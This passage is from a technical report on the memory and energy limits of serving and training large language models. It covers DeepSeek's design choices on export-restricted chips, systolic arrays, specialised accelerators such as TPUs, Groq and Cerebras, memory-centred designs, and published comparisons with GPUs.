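A training program can store the intermediate results of only a few layers and recalculate the rest when the backward pass needs them. Gholami and colleagues cite up to 5× less memory for 20% more arithmetic. For the 13-billion-weight model described earlier, a fivefold saving would shrink the intermediate results from about 2.5 TB to 0.5 TB. Including the weights and running averages, the total would fall from about 2.6 TB, the memory of 33 H100s, to 0.64 TB, the memory of eight. Gholami and colleagues also credit Microsoft's ZeRO software with training models eight times as large in the same memory by removing duplicate copies of the data used to update the weights.

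Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate servers. On a shared server, a long prompt delays the next token for every other user, and neither phase can run at the batch size that suits it. Ma and Patterson say that separating the phases allows batching that makes decode less memory-bound. DeepSeek uses large batches for prefill and spreads the experts over a different number of chips in each phase. Zhao and colleagues do not measure the gain from separation alone.

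The drawback is that each KV cache must move from one server to the other. A 4,096-token cache of 1.3 GB takes about 27 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB/s connection, while the prefill that produced it takes at least 580 milliseconds on one H100. DeepSeek-V3's smaller cache would take 6 milliseconds to send.

### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. The H800 does matrix arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links carry 400 GB/s instead of 900. Its ridge point for data sent over the links is therefore about 4,900 FLOPs per byte, compared with about 2,200 on the H100. The two-chip split of a 70B model described earlier does 4,096 FLOPs per byte sent, so it is limited by compute on an H100 but by the links on an H800.

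DeepSeek therefore put different layers on different chips during training instead of splitting single multiplications across them. It also sent data between experts while the chips did the arithmetic for other steps. Zhao and colleagues explain the main design choices as responses to hardware limits.

| Hardware limit | Design choice | Effect or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow links inside a server | No splitting of single multiplications in training | Some chips idle at the start and end of each step |
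| Network between servers about four times slower than the links inside | Each token's eight experts sit on at most four servers | At most four copies of a token cross the network, instead of eight |
| Limited memory and arithmetic | 8-bit numbers in training | Accuracy loss below 0.25% in tests |
| Limited arithmetic | Mixture of experts | 250 billion FLOPs per token |
| Memory bandwidth in decode | Latent attention | 70 KB of cache per token |
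| One token per pass | One guessed token per pass | Generation 1.8 times as fast |

DeepSeek put 32 experts on each server and required every token to choose experts from at most four servers. Links inside a server are faster than the network between servers, so the sending chip transmits a token only once to each chosen server, and the chips there pass it on among themselves. Communication took up to 20 of each GPU's cores during training (an H100 has 132).

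These choices did not keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Utilisation was 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts the arithmetic of attention. Much of the work ran in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. If all the work had run in 8 bits, utilisation would have been about 20%. Each 20-second training step included about 2 seconds of idle time in the sequence of layers.

The DeepSeek case also does not show how much each change contributed. DeepSeek tested the changes on smaller models, including 8-bit training on models with 16 and 230 billion weights, and then combined them in one full training run. Retraining the full model without each change in turn would have been too expensive.

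*DeepSeek-V4* tests faster communication more cleanly. DeepSeek dropped the limit of four servers per token and wrote a routine that processes experts in small groups, computing one group while the tokens for the next are in transit. On the same chips, this made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong program without the overlap, and work that needs quick answers, such as reinforcement learning rollouts, up to 1.96 times as fast.

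The report also calculates how much link bandwidth is enough. For each token an expert processes, the chip does 6hd FLOPs and exchanges 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers representing the token and d is the expert's width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte for V4-Pro, regardless of batch size. An H100 at full 8-bit speed would need about 320 GB/s, which its links provide but the H800's would not. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real need is lower. Beyond the required bandwidth, faster links bring little benefit, and DeepSeek advises hardware makers to aim for this balance between compute and link bandwidth instead of raising bandwidth without limit.

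Zhao and colleagues still ask hardware makers for several changes:

- Matrix units should keep more digits when they add up 8-bit products. The H800 discards some, which makes training large models less stable.
- Chips should apply the scaling factors of quantised numbers inside the matrix units. The H800 has to send partial results to its general-purpose cores for this.
- A separate processor should handle network traffic, which now occupies the GPU's cores.
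- Chips should compress data on its way to other chips. DeepSeek developed an 8-bit format for this that was more accurate than the usual ones, but abandoned it because converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% to the cost of communication.
- Memory should sit directly on top of the processor, where it could supply data much faster than HBM does.

Some of this has happened. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, support scaling factors for small blocks of numbers.

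### A real limit that depends on the algorithm

The gains from these methods are evidence that the memory limit is real. Speculative decoding provides the clearest evidence, because it produces tokens 1.8 times as fast even though the chip does more arithmetic, which could not happen if arithmetic were the limit. Other methods are weaker evidence. A mixture of experts reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic, and quantised weights can speed up both, so the gain could come from either. DeepSeek's 4-bit cache is easier to interpret, because the program converts the numbers back to a longer format before using them. The short format therefore reduces storage and memory traffic but not arithmetic.

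The same gains show that the limit depends on the algorithm. In the 70-billion-weight example, shorter number formats raise the maximum share of the H100's arithmetic capacity that decode can use from 4% to 79%. The cache per token shrank 79-fold from DeepSeek-V3 to V4.1-Flash, which was released less than two years later. By comparison, bandwidth per GPU roughly doubled from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to its Rubin chips.

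Operators can apply weight quantisation, FlashAttention and separate servers to a model they already have. To use shared key-value heads, latent attention or mixtures of experts, they would have to retrain the model, or at least adapt it, because these are design choices made before training.

### Whether the gains continue

Each way of shrinking the cache has a limit. V4.1-Flash stores its main cache in 4 bits, so a shorter format could save at most another factor of four, and Gholami and colleagues find going below 4 bits difficult even for weights. Of the 38 layers that use the whole conversation, only four store cache entries for it, so reducing that number could also save at most another factor of four. Merging more tokens into each entry has no fixed limit, but eventually loses detail that the model needs. Even so, DeepSeek cut the cache by a further factor of four between V4-Flash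 and V4.1-Flash, both from 2026.

Longer conversations use up much of the memory saved by a smaller cache. A million-token conversation in V4.1-Flash takes 0.9 GB of cache, compared with 1.3 GB for 4,096 tokens in a model shaped like Llama 3 70B. The cache per token is 368 times smaller, but the conversation is 244 times longer. DeepSeek also made the model larger, from 284 billion weights in V4-Flash to 552 billion in V4.1-Flash, not counting the lookup tables. Ma and Patterson list other trends that increase the need for memory, including reasoning models, images and video, and systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt.

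Agents are also changing the mix of work, because they read far more than they write. Each tool returns text that the model has to process, a step called prefill. DeepSeek still considers prefill compute-intensive, and V4.1-Flash runs most of a prompt through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The later layers compute their long-range cache entries from the output of the 20th, so only the last 128 tokens of the prompt have to go through all 40. This nearly halves the arithmetic of prefill, which matters only where arithmetic is a significant part of the cost.

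## How specialised accelerators save energy and time, and where the savings end

Engineers can change the chip instead of rewriting the program. A specialised accelerator does the same multiplications as a GPU but spends less energy on the work around them. Using less energy per operation also lets a chip run faster, because cooling limits how much power it can draw. Jouppi (2025), one of the designers of Google's TPUs, explains in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that until about 2004 smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without producing more heat per unit of area. Since then, each generation has produced more heat per unit of area, and a designer who wants more operations per second has to make each one use less energy.

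### What an operation and a byte cost

Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, gave figures for this energy use on 45-nanometre chips, a generation then already a few years old. The table below lists his figures, as reported in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), beside newer estimates derived from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). One picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

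| Step | Horowitz, 45 nm | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One floating-point operation | 0.4–3.7 pJ | 0.15 pJ (16-bit) |
| Moving 64 bits within the chip | 10–100 pJ (cache read) | 38 pJ (across the chip) |
| Reading 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 320 pJ |

The type of memory explains much of the fall in the last row. Ma and Patterson list a module of ordinary server memory that delivers 51 GB/s on 12 watts, or about 1,900 pJ per 64 bits, which is no better than Horowitz's range. An HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 GB/s on 40 watts, or about 195 pJ per 64 bits. HBM is roughly ten times as efficient per byte, but reading a 16-bit number from it still takes about 300 times as much energy as one operation on that number.

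In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on one H100, generating a token for a single user takes 70 GB of reading and 140 billion FLOPs. At the newer estimates, the energy divides as follows:

- reading the weights from DRAM: 2.8 joules
- moving them across the chip: 0.34 joules
- arithmetic: 0.02 joules

Data movement accounts for over 99% of this energy. With Horowitz's older figures, DRAM alone accounts for at least 89%. If seven users share each pass over the weights, DRAM energy falls to about 0.45 joules per token, but data movement still accounts for 96%.

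These percentages leave out the power a chip draws regardless of its workload, such as leakage through its transistors. In tests by Golden and colleagues, Nvidia GPUs drew 45% to 60% of their rated power during decode. At that rate, an H100, rated at 700 watts, would use 7 to 9 joules in the 21 milliseconds it needs to read the weights. The DRAM reads would account for about a third of that, and much of the rest would go to circuits that are mostly idle. A chip with fewer arithmetic units could save some of this energy without changing the memory.

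In prefill, by contrast, arithmetic uses more energy than reading the weights. A 4,096-token prompt needs 573 trillion FLOPs, or 86 joules of arithmetic, but reads the weights only once, for 2.8 joules. An H100 running at its rated power for the 0.58 seconds this takes would use about 400 joules. The remaining energy, roughly four-fifths of the total, would go to on-chip memory, wires, control circuits and leakage. Specialised accelerators reduce this part.

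### How a systolic array reuses data

A systolic array is a grid of small cells, each with a multiplier, an adder and room for a few numbers. The first TPU loads one weight into each cell before it starts computing. The weights then stay in place while the inputs move across the grid and the sums move down it.

In this example, a two-by-two grid of cells holds the weights 2 and 5 in its top row and 4 and 1 in its bottom row. The numbers 3 and 10 represent one token.

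1. In the first clock cycle, 3 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and gets 6.
2. In the second, 3 moves right and meets the weight 5, which gives 15. The 6 moves down to the bottom-left cell, where 10 has just arrived. That cell adds 10 × 4 and sends out 46, the first result.
3. In the third, 10 moves right and 15 moves down. The bottom-right cell adds 10 × 1 to 15 and sends out 25, the second result.

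The array reads each input from memory once and uses it in two multiplications. The next token's inputs follow one cycle behind, so every cell stays busy once the array is full.

The first TPU's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, so each input took part in 256 multiplications. An ordinary processor core reads three numbers from its registers for each multiplication and addition, and writes one back. To do the work of one token's pass through a grid of this size, such a core would need about 262,000 register accesses, while the array reads 256 inputs and writes 256 results. According to Jouppi, the design reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

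Using each byte read from memory in several multiplications saves energy. *Scale-out Systolic Arrays* (2022) reports that, in a 28-nanometre design, an 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.4 pJ and reading one byte from on-chip SRAM takes 2.7 pJ. If each multiplication needed its own read, reading would take almost seven times as much energy as arithmetic. Using each byte four times lowers the reading energy to 0.68 pJ per multiplication, and using it 128 times lowers it to 0.02 pJ.

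*TPU v4* (2023) gives those reuse counts for Nvidia's A100, which multiplies in 4 × 4 blocks, and Google's TPU v4, which uses a 128 × 128 grid. The paper suggests this difference as one possible reason the A100 drew 30% to 90% more power in its tests, but says more work is needed to settle the question.

A systolic array saves much less in decode. It avoids rereading the inputs, but it still has to load 65,536 weights to fill a 256 × 256 grid. Prefill uses those weights for thousands of tokens, while decode for a single user uses them for one token before loading the next 65,536. Kiyawat and colleagues add that a large grid is fully efficient only when the matrices are large in every dimension. With eight users, decode multiplies matrices with only eight rows, so their proposed design uses many 8 × 8 arrays side by side.

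### What else specialisation removes

A processor also spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction. The first TPU had only five main instructions, according to *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. One loaded weights, another multiplied matrices, and the average instruction ran for more than ten clock cycles. A matrix instruction that runs for ten cycles triggers about 655,000 multiplications. The chip had no branches (instructions that choose what to do next). Software decided which data each on-chip buffer held, so the chip didn't need the circuits a cache uses to track its contents.

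GPUs keep many programs ready to run so that their cores can switch to another one while data arrives. This takes 27 MiB of registers on the A100, compared with 0.25 MiB on the TPU v4. According to *TPU v4*, power generally grows with the square root of a memory's size, which implies that each access to the A100's registers takes about ten times as much energy. Google used some of the space for SRAM buffers instead. Switching on an extra 128 MB of SRAM made the TPU v4 1.18 times as fast and gave it 1.24 times the performance per watt.

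Specialised chips can also drop digits neural networks do not need. Google's training software calculated in 32 bits but saved space by storing only the leading 16 bits of each number. According to Jouppi, the designers of the second TPU built smaller multipliers that took these 16-bit inputs, and added up the products in 32 bits. The results matched those of the existing software. Most AI chips, including Nvidia's, now support this 16-bit format, called BF16.

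### GPUs have specialised too

The peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU on neural-network arithmetic rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided the gain into four factors in a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× |
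| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× |

The chip area and energy a multiplier needs grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 gives a gain of about 16×. The gain from instructions resembles the TPU's gain from its matrix instruction, because one instruction now triggers a whole block of multiplications. Only the 2.5× gain from manufacturing would have helped every program. The other three gains multiply to 400×, and they help neural networks far more than general computing.

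GPUs now include much of what first set TPUs apart. Dividing a chip's rated power by its peak 16-bit speed gives a rough measure of its energy per operation. From the specifications in Patel and Singh, this is 1.28 pJ for the A100, 0.71 for the H100 and 0.44 for the B200. Amazon's custom chip, Trainium2, is no better than the H100, at 0.75. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, uses about 0.26, which is 40% less than the B200, though Ironwood is about a year newer. These figures are based on rated power, not measured power, so small differences mean little.

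Dally's factors all speed up arithmetic, but for ordinary matrices only one of them, the use of smaller numbers, also makes better use of memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's count, bandwidth per Nvidia GPU rose 17× over the same decade. Because 8-bit numbers take a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones, the newer GPU could read about 70 times as many numbers per second. Arithmetic on ordinary matrices became 500 times as fast, even without the factor for skipping zeros.

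### How each design gets its data

The designs differ most in where they keep the weights and the KV cache. The table uses specifications from Patel and Singh. The last column is the time to read the whole memory once. This is also the shortest possible time per token if weights and caches fill the memory and each decoding step reads all of it.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) | Time to read all memory |
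|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 | 295 | 24 ms |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 95 GB HBM | 2.76 | 166 | 34 ms |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 192 GB HBM | 7.37 | 313 | 26 ms |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 96 GB HBM | 2.9 | 230 | 33 ms |
| Groq LPU | 188 | 0.23 GB SRAM | 80 | 2.4 | 3 µs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | at most 125,000 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | at most 6 | 2 µs |

Cerebras publishes only a peak that assumes sparsity, so its speed for ordinary matrices is lower.

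#### Arithmetic grids with HBM

Google and Amazon pair matrix units with the same kind of memory as Nvidia, and their chips' ridge points fall in the same range. The memory wall also appears between generations of TPU. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* puts Ironwood's peak arithmetic at 10 times that of the TPU v5p and its memory bandwidth at 2.7 times. The tenfold figure compares 8-bit operations on Ironwood with 16-bit operations on the v5p. In 16 bits the gain is fivefold, so the ridge point still almost doubles.

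Like GPUs, these chips also depend on HBM suppliers. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 1.35× between 2023 and 2025, because stacks with more dies are harder to manufacture. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved from 2022 to 2025.

#### Weights in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras put the weights in SRAM on the processor. Groq's chip can read 80 TB/s, about 24 times as much as an H100, and its ridge point is low enough that even decode for one user can use about a fifth to a half of its arithmetic capacity. SRAM also takes less energy to read. At the 2.7 pJ per byte given earlier, reading the 70-billion-weight model once would take 0.19 joules, compared with 2.8 joules from DRAM.

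The drawback is that each Groq chip holds only 230 MB, so the weights of a 70-billion-weight model alone need more than 300 chips at 8 bits. Patel and Singh report that a service for a model of this size uses about 576 chips in nine racks and gives each user about 300 tokens per second, or one token every 3.3 milliseconds. A chip can read its entire memory in 3 microseconds, so even if all 576 chips worked one after another, reading would take at most 1.7 milliseconds. At least half of the time must go to something else, most likely traffic between chips. Patel and Singh estimate that the service uses 1 to 3 joules per token, several times what the SRAM reads should need.

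Cerebras avoids many of the links between chips by making one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Each wafer has 44 GB of SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model would fit on two wafers at 8 bits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights, would need more than six even at 4 bits, before counting any KV caches.

Both companies later had to add external DRAM, though Ma and Patterson consider the SRAM-only approach plausible for when the companies were founded, about a decade ago. Buyers still want the speed. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion, and OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. Customers may accept a high cost per token for the fast answers these deals are meant to provide, so the deals are weak evidence that SRAM is the cheapest way to serve models in bulk.

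#### Circuits fixed for one kind of model

The start-up Etched designs a chip, Sohu, whose circuits carry out only the operations of a transformer. It removes more of the instruction handling and flexible cores than a TPU does, and should help most with prefill. It cannot do much for decode on its own. In the example with seven users, arithmetic took 4% of the energy, so a chip that used no energy for arithmetic would save at most 4%, plus whatever it saved on idle circuits.

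Another start-up, Taalas, builds the weights of a particular model into the chip's circuits, so they no longer have to be read from memory. In the seven-user example, weights make up 10 of the 11.3 GB read per token, and KV caches make up the other 1.3 GB. If those caches stayed in memory as fast as the H100's, the limit would rise from 295 to about 2,500 tokens per second. However, the operator would need new chips for every new model.

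#### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Designers can build separate chips for prefill, which needs arithmetic, and decode, which needs memory. Cutting memory bandwidth slowed prefill only slightly in the *SPAD* simulations, so a prefill chip could use cheaper memory. In September 2025 Nvidia announced such a chip, Rubin CPX, which uses graphics-card memory instead of HBM. Three months later it licensed a Groq design suited to decode. Patel and Singh report that Google is dividing its eighth TPU generation into a training chip and an inference chip.

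An operator that buys separate chips for prefill and decode sets the balance between the two phases when it buys the hardware. Suppose it buys just enough of each chip to keep both kinds busy. If its customers then switch to agents that read twice as much for every token they write, the prefill chips limit throughput and the decode chips sit idle half the time. An operator with identical GPUs can move some of them from decode to prefill when the workload changes.

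#### Cheaper memory in larger amounts

Each Qualcomm AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, the memory used in phones. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, an LPDDR5 module holds about five times as much per watt as an HBM4 stack but moves only about 40% as much data per watt. Qualcomm has not disclosed the card's bandwidth. If the card used 48 of the 16 GB modules in that comparison, it could read 2.4 TB/s, or its full memory in about 0.3 seconds. If it served as many users as its memory could hold, each would get about three tokens per second, which is acceptable for overnight jobs but too slow for conversation.

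### Moving arithmetic towards the memory

The connections to HBM run along the edges of the processor, which limits how many a chip can have. Several proposals avoid this limit by moving the arithmetic closer to the data. This is the kind of specialisation aimed most directly at decode. Ma and Patterson compare the trade-offs of processing-in-memory, which puts the arithmetic units on the DRAM die itself, and processing-near-memory, which puts them on a separate die close by.

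| Proposal | Gain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Processing-in-memory | 5–10× the usual bandwidth per watt | Slow logic, less memory per die, software must cut the model into pieces of 32–64 MB |
| Processing-near-memory | 2–5× the usual bandwidth per watt | Data still leaves the DRAM die |
| Arithmetic in the bottom die of an HBM stack | Same bandwidth, 2–3× less power | Heat |
| Custom 3D stacking of memory and processor | More bandwidth than HBM, at less power per byte | Heat, and no standard interface |
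| High-bandwidth flash | About 10× the capacity of HBM | Wears out with writing, reads take microseconds to start |

Ma and Patterson prefer processing-near-memory for data centres, mostly because of the software. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-weight model would have to be split into 1,100 to 2,200 pieces for processing-in-memory, and the pieces should rarely need to exchange data. Processing-near-memory can use pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so three to five are enough. Phones run smaller models for one user, which makes splitting easier, and Ma and Patterson think processing-in-memory could work there.

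Manufacturing is the other difficulty, because a DRAM factory optimises its process for dense storage. According to Kiyawat and colleagues, logic made that way takes up ten times the area and runs more slowly. Earlier designs that put arithmetic beside the memory cells lost 25% to 75% of their memory density. Kiyawat and colleagues propose a module called Sangam, which keeps the memory on DRAM dies and puts the arithmetic on a separate logic die in the same package. In their own simulator, it decodes 6.4 to 10.3 times as fast as an H100 for three models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Nobody has built the module, so the figures show what it could achieve if the packaging and software work as planned. Kiyawat and colleagues expect the GPU to remain faster at large prefill multiplications.

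Stacking memory on the processor replaces the connections along the processor's edge with thousands of vertical ones across its area. It also puts a hot processor against memory and leaves less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which would slow decode little because most of the arithmetic units are idle during decode. Putting arithmetic into the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut the energy of DRAM reads in the single-user example from 2.8 joules per token to between 0.9 and 1.4 joules, if the two- to threefold power saving applied to all of it. The user would not get tokens any faster, because the bandwidth is the same.

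High-bandwidth flash would increase memory capacity. A stack would hold 512 GB and deliver 1,638 GB/s, the same bandwidth as a 48 GB HBM4 stack, at up to twice the power. Reading the full stack would take 0.3 seconds, so the flash suits models that store many weights but use few of them per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so generating one token for a single user would require reading 37 GB at 8 bits per weight, which would take 23 milliseconds. The KV cache would have to stay in DRAM.

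### Where the savings end

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue in *The Accelerator Wall* that the gains from specialisation diminish. They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to model how much chips gain from better transistors alone, then examined how accelerators had improved in areas such as Bitcoin mining and video decoding. They attributed the rest of the improvement to specialisation. There are only so many good ways to arrange a given number of transistors for one task, and after designers find them, further progress depends on more transistors, which manufacturers now deliver more slowly.

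By the energy figures above, an H100 at full speed spends about 0.71 pJ per operation, of which the arithmetic takes about 0.15. A chip that spent energy only on the arithmetic, made with the same manufacturing process and using the same number format, would therefore be less than five times as efficient. Two of Dally's largest factors also look hard to repeat. Going from 8 bits to 2 would in principle give another 16×, but models lose accuracy below 4 bits. Little instruction overhead is left to remove when one instruction already starts a whole matrix multiplication.

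The wall limits what designers can do with a fixed number of transistors on a fixed task, but the number of transistors and the task can both change. DeepSeek's engineers changed the model so that it needed fewer bytes, which rearranging transistors could not have done. Stacked memory adds bandwidth from outside the processor. The wall is therefore a strong argument against expecting another thousandfold gain from better matrix units, but a much weaker one against memory-centred designs, whose largest gains are still untested in production.

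A harder problem is that models change while engineers are designing custom chips for them. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* that neural networks grow about 1.5× a year and that new kinds of network keep changing the workload. At that rate, if a chip takes two years to design and serves for three, networks will be about 7.6 times as large at the end of its life as when its design began. Google began its first TPU in late 2013. By late 2014, while the chip was still in manufacturing, its engineers had realised that they were short of hardware for training, and the chip could only run trained models.

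Language models outgrew the SRAM on Groq's and Cerebras's chips. Attention has also changed since then. DeepSeek redesigned its attention layers between V3 and V4, in less than two years. A chip whose circuits handled only the older form would have to send the new steps to another processor. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), identifies this as a common way for custom chips to lose their energy advantage. The other cause it describes is frequent traffic to off-chip memory, which occurs during decode.

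Chip designers can reduce the risk by specialising less. Google started its second TPU from a conventional processor design for long lists of numbers and added matrix units, so programmers could still write new operations in software. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, avoid the problem but run somewhat more slowly. Both approaches lose part of the saving. Etched is betting that the transformer will last long enough to justify a chip built only for it. The transformer's basic structure has survived since 2017, but the attention step, which determines much of the memory traffic, has changed the most.

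Specialised arithmetic adds no memory bandwidth, and the first TPU is the clearest example. It could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second but read its weights through two channels of ordinary DDR3 memory, which together carry about 34 GB/s. Its ridge point was therefore about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic. A program had to use each weight well over a thousand times per read to keep its grid of multipliers busy.

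A designer who saves space and power on arithmetic can use them for memory, as Google did with the TPU v4's SRAM and Groq did to a much greater extent. GPU makers can do the same, as Nvidia did with the faster HBM on the H200 and B200. For any design that relies on HBM, the gain for decode comes from the amount of memory added, and a GPU can have as much of it as a TPU. The designs that offer something GPUs currently lack keep weights in SRAM or move arithmetic next to the DRAM, but they require hundreds of chips per model or software and packaging that engineers have yet to prove at scale.

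## How specialised accelerators compare with GPUs in use

Specifications and energy figures suggest what a specialised chip could save, but measuring the actual savings requires running the same models on that chip and on GPUs. Google published such a test of its first TPU, and its engineers also estimated how much more they would have gained from faster memory.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google's engineers projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force the company to double its data centres. Google therefore designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained models, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and kept buying GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, which Google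 used in the same data centres.

The six test programs represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference. The two MLPs, networks in which each output of a layer depends on all of that layer's inputs, made up 61% of TPU use. The two LSTMs, which process text or speech one step at a time, made up 29%. The two CNNs, which analyse images, made up 5%.

On an average weighted by use, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast as a K80 processor and 29.2 times as fast as the Haswell. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. The comparison somewhat favours the TPU. Google ran the K80s at 560 MHz instead of their maximum of 875 MHz, because the faster setting would have meant fewer cards per server. It also excluded a newer Nvidia design that lacked the error correction Google required. The TPU calculated with 8-bit integers and the K80 with floating-point numbers, so part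 of the gain came from a shorter number format that GPUs later adopted.

| Program | Operations per byte of weights read | Cycles spent waiting for weights | Speed (trillion operations/s, peak 92) | Speed relative to the K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 400 | 70% | 12.3 | 16.7× |
| MLP1 | 336 | 58% | 9.7 | 60× |
| LSTM0 | 128 | 74% | 3.7 | 8× |
| LSTM1 | 192 | 79% | 2.8 | 1× |
| CNN0 | 5,776 | 0% | 86.0 | 25.4× |
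| CNN1 | 3,500 | 35% | 14.1 | 26.3× |

The TPU's ridge point is about 2,700 operations per byte, so the first four programs are far into the memory-bound region of the roofline. At 400 operations per byte and 34 GB/s, MLP0 could run at no more than 13.6 trillion operations per second, and it reached 12.3 trillion. A program's average intensity can hide memory-bound layers. CNN1's average is above the ridge point, but four of its layers do only 64 operations per byte, and the chip mostly waited for weights during those layers.

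The TPU outperformed the K80 on memory-bound programs even though the K80 had almost five times its memory bandwidth. Response-time limits explain much of this. The developers of MLP0 wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could meet that limit only with batches of 16, and so reached only 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU could process batches of 200 in the same time and reached 80% of its maximum. It therefore used each weight 12.5 times as often per read from memory, and each weight took up one byte instead of the four that the K80 probably needed. Without the deadline, the TPU's lead on MLP0 would have been 7.7× instead of 16.7×.

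Jouppi and colleagues built a performance model of the chip and changed one part of the design at a time to separate the effects of arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The model's cycle counts matched the hardware's to within about 8% on average.

- Four times the memory bandwidth made the programs three times as fast on average.
- Four times the clock speed did almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs, and roughly doubled the speed of the CNNs.
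- A 512 × 512 grid, with four times as many multipliers, was slightly slower. LSTM1 uses 600 × 600 matrices, which take nine steps and 18 microseconds on the 256 × 256 grid. The larger grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

They then modelled a TPU with the K80's type of memory, which would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold. This version would have been 3.2 times as fast as the real TPU on an average weighted by use, including time spent exchanging data with the host computer. The chip would have been about 10% larger, and a server's power budget would have risen from 861 to about 900 watts.

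The specialised design, short number format and larger batches together made the TPU about 15 times as fast as the K80. More multipliers would not have made it faster, but GPU-class memory would have roughly tripled its speed. That gain did not depend on specialisation, since a GPU already on sale used the same memory.

### Independent tests in 2026

GPUs have since gained their own matrix units and short number formats, so a modern custom chip starts with less of an advantage. Golden and colleagues, from Harvard University and Meta, compared Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X with five specialised accelerators: Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Intel's Gaudi and Google's TPU v5e.

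The researchers measured the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B at small batch sizes. Cerebras took 23% as long as an H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. The Groq and SambaNova figures come from those companies' online services, because the machines available to the researchers did not support the model. For larger models, they calculated speed and energy from specifications and the number of chips needed. With Llama 3.1 70B and 128,000 tokens of context, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy for small batches, while SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU became competitive at larger ones. For a model with 405 billion weights, the H100 and MI300X were among the best choices even with one user. Groq was among the best for decode only if the researchers ignored the time its many chips spend communicating.

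Idle power matters because few services are busy all day. The Nvidia and AMD chips drew about 20% of their rated power when idle, Gaudi 30%, SambaNova 40% and Cerebras 80%. Golden and colleagues calculate that a Cerebras system must be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. An operator whose traffic falls sharply at night could lose the energy saving.

Software was the biggest practical obstacle. It took about a year and a half of coordination with Groq to get a Llama model running on nine of its racks, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would work. On the H100, switching off recent software improvements made each token take up to 2.14 times as long. Even so, Golden and colleagues attribute most of the differences in speed to hardware.

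The study leaves out Amazon's Trainium, Google's newer TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it covers just the first generation of Gaudi, the only one available to rent from Amazon's cloud. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing types of design than for choosing what to buy in 2026.

MLCommons' MLPerf benchmarks are less useful for comparing specialised accelerators with GPUs. Companies choose which systems to enter and tune their own entries, and Golden and colleagues say the benchmarks cover CPUs, GPUs and, recently, some TPUs. The November 2026 Vera Rubin results given earlier show the trade-off between total output and speed per user on one Nvidia system, but they do not compare it with a custom chip.

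#### TPUs on InferenceX

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark, covers newer chips. According to *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis publishes the script and log behind every result so that anyone with the same hardware can repeat it. The benchmark's listed supporters include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, whose chips it tests. One part uses prompts and answers of fixed length. Another, AgentX, replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, with a growing history, pauses between turns and subagents working in parallel.

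*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) gave the first outside results for Google's TPU v7, also called Ironwood. The tests served Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit precision, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

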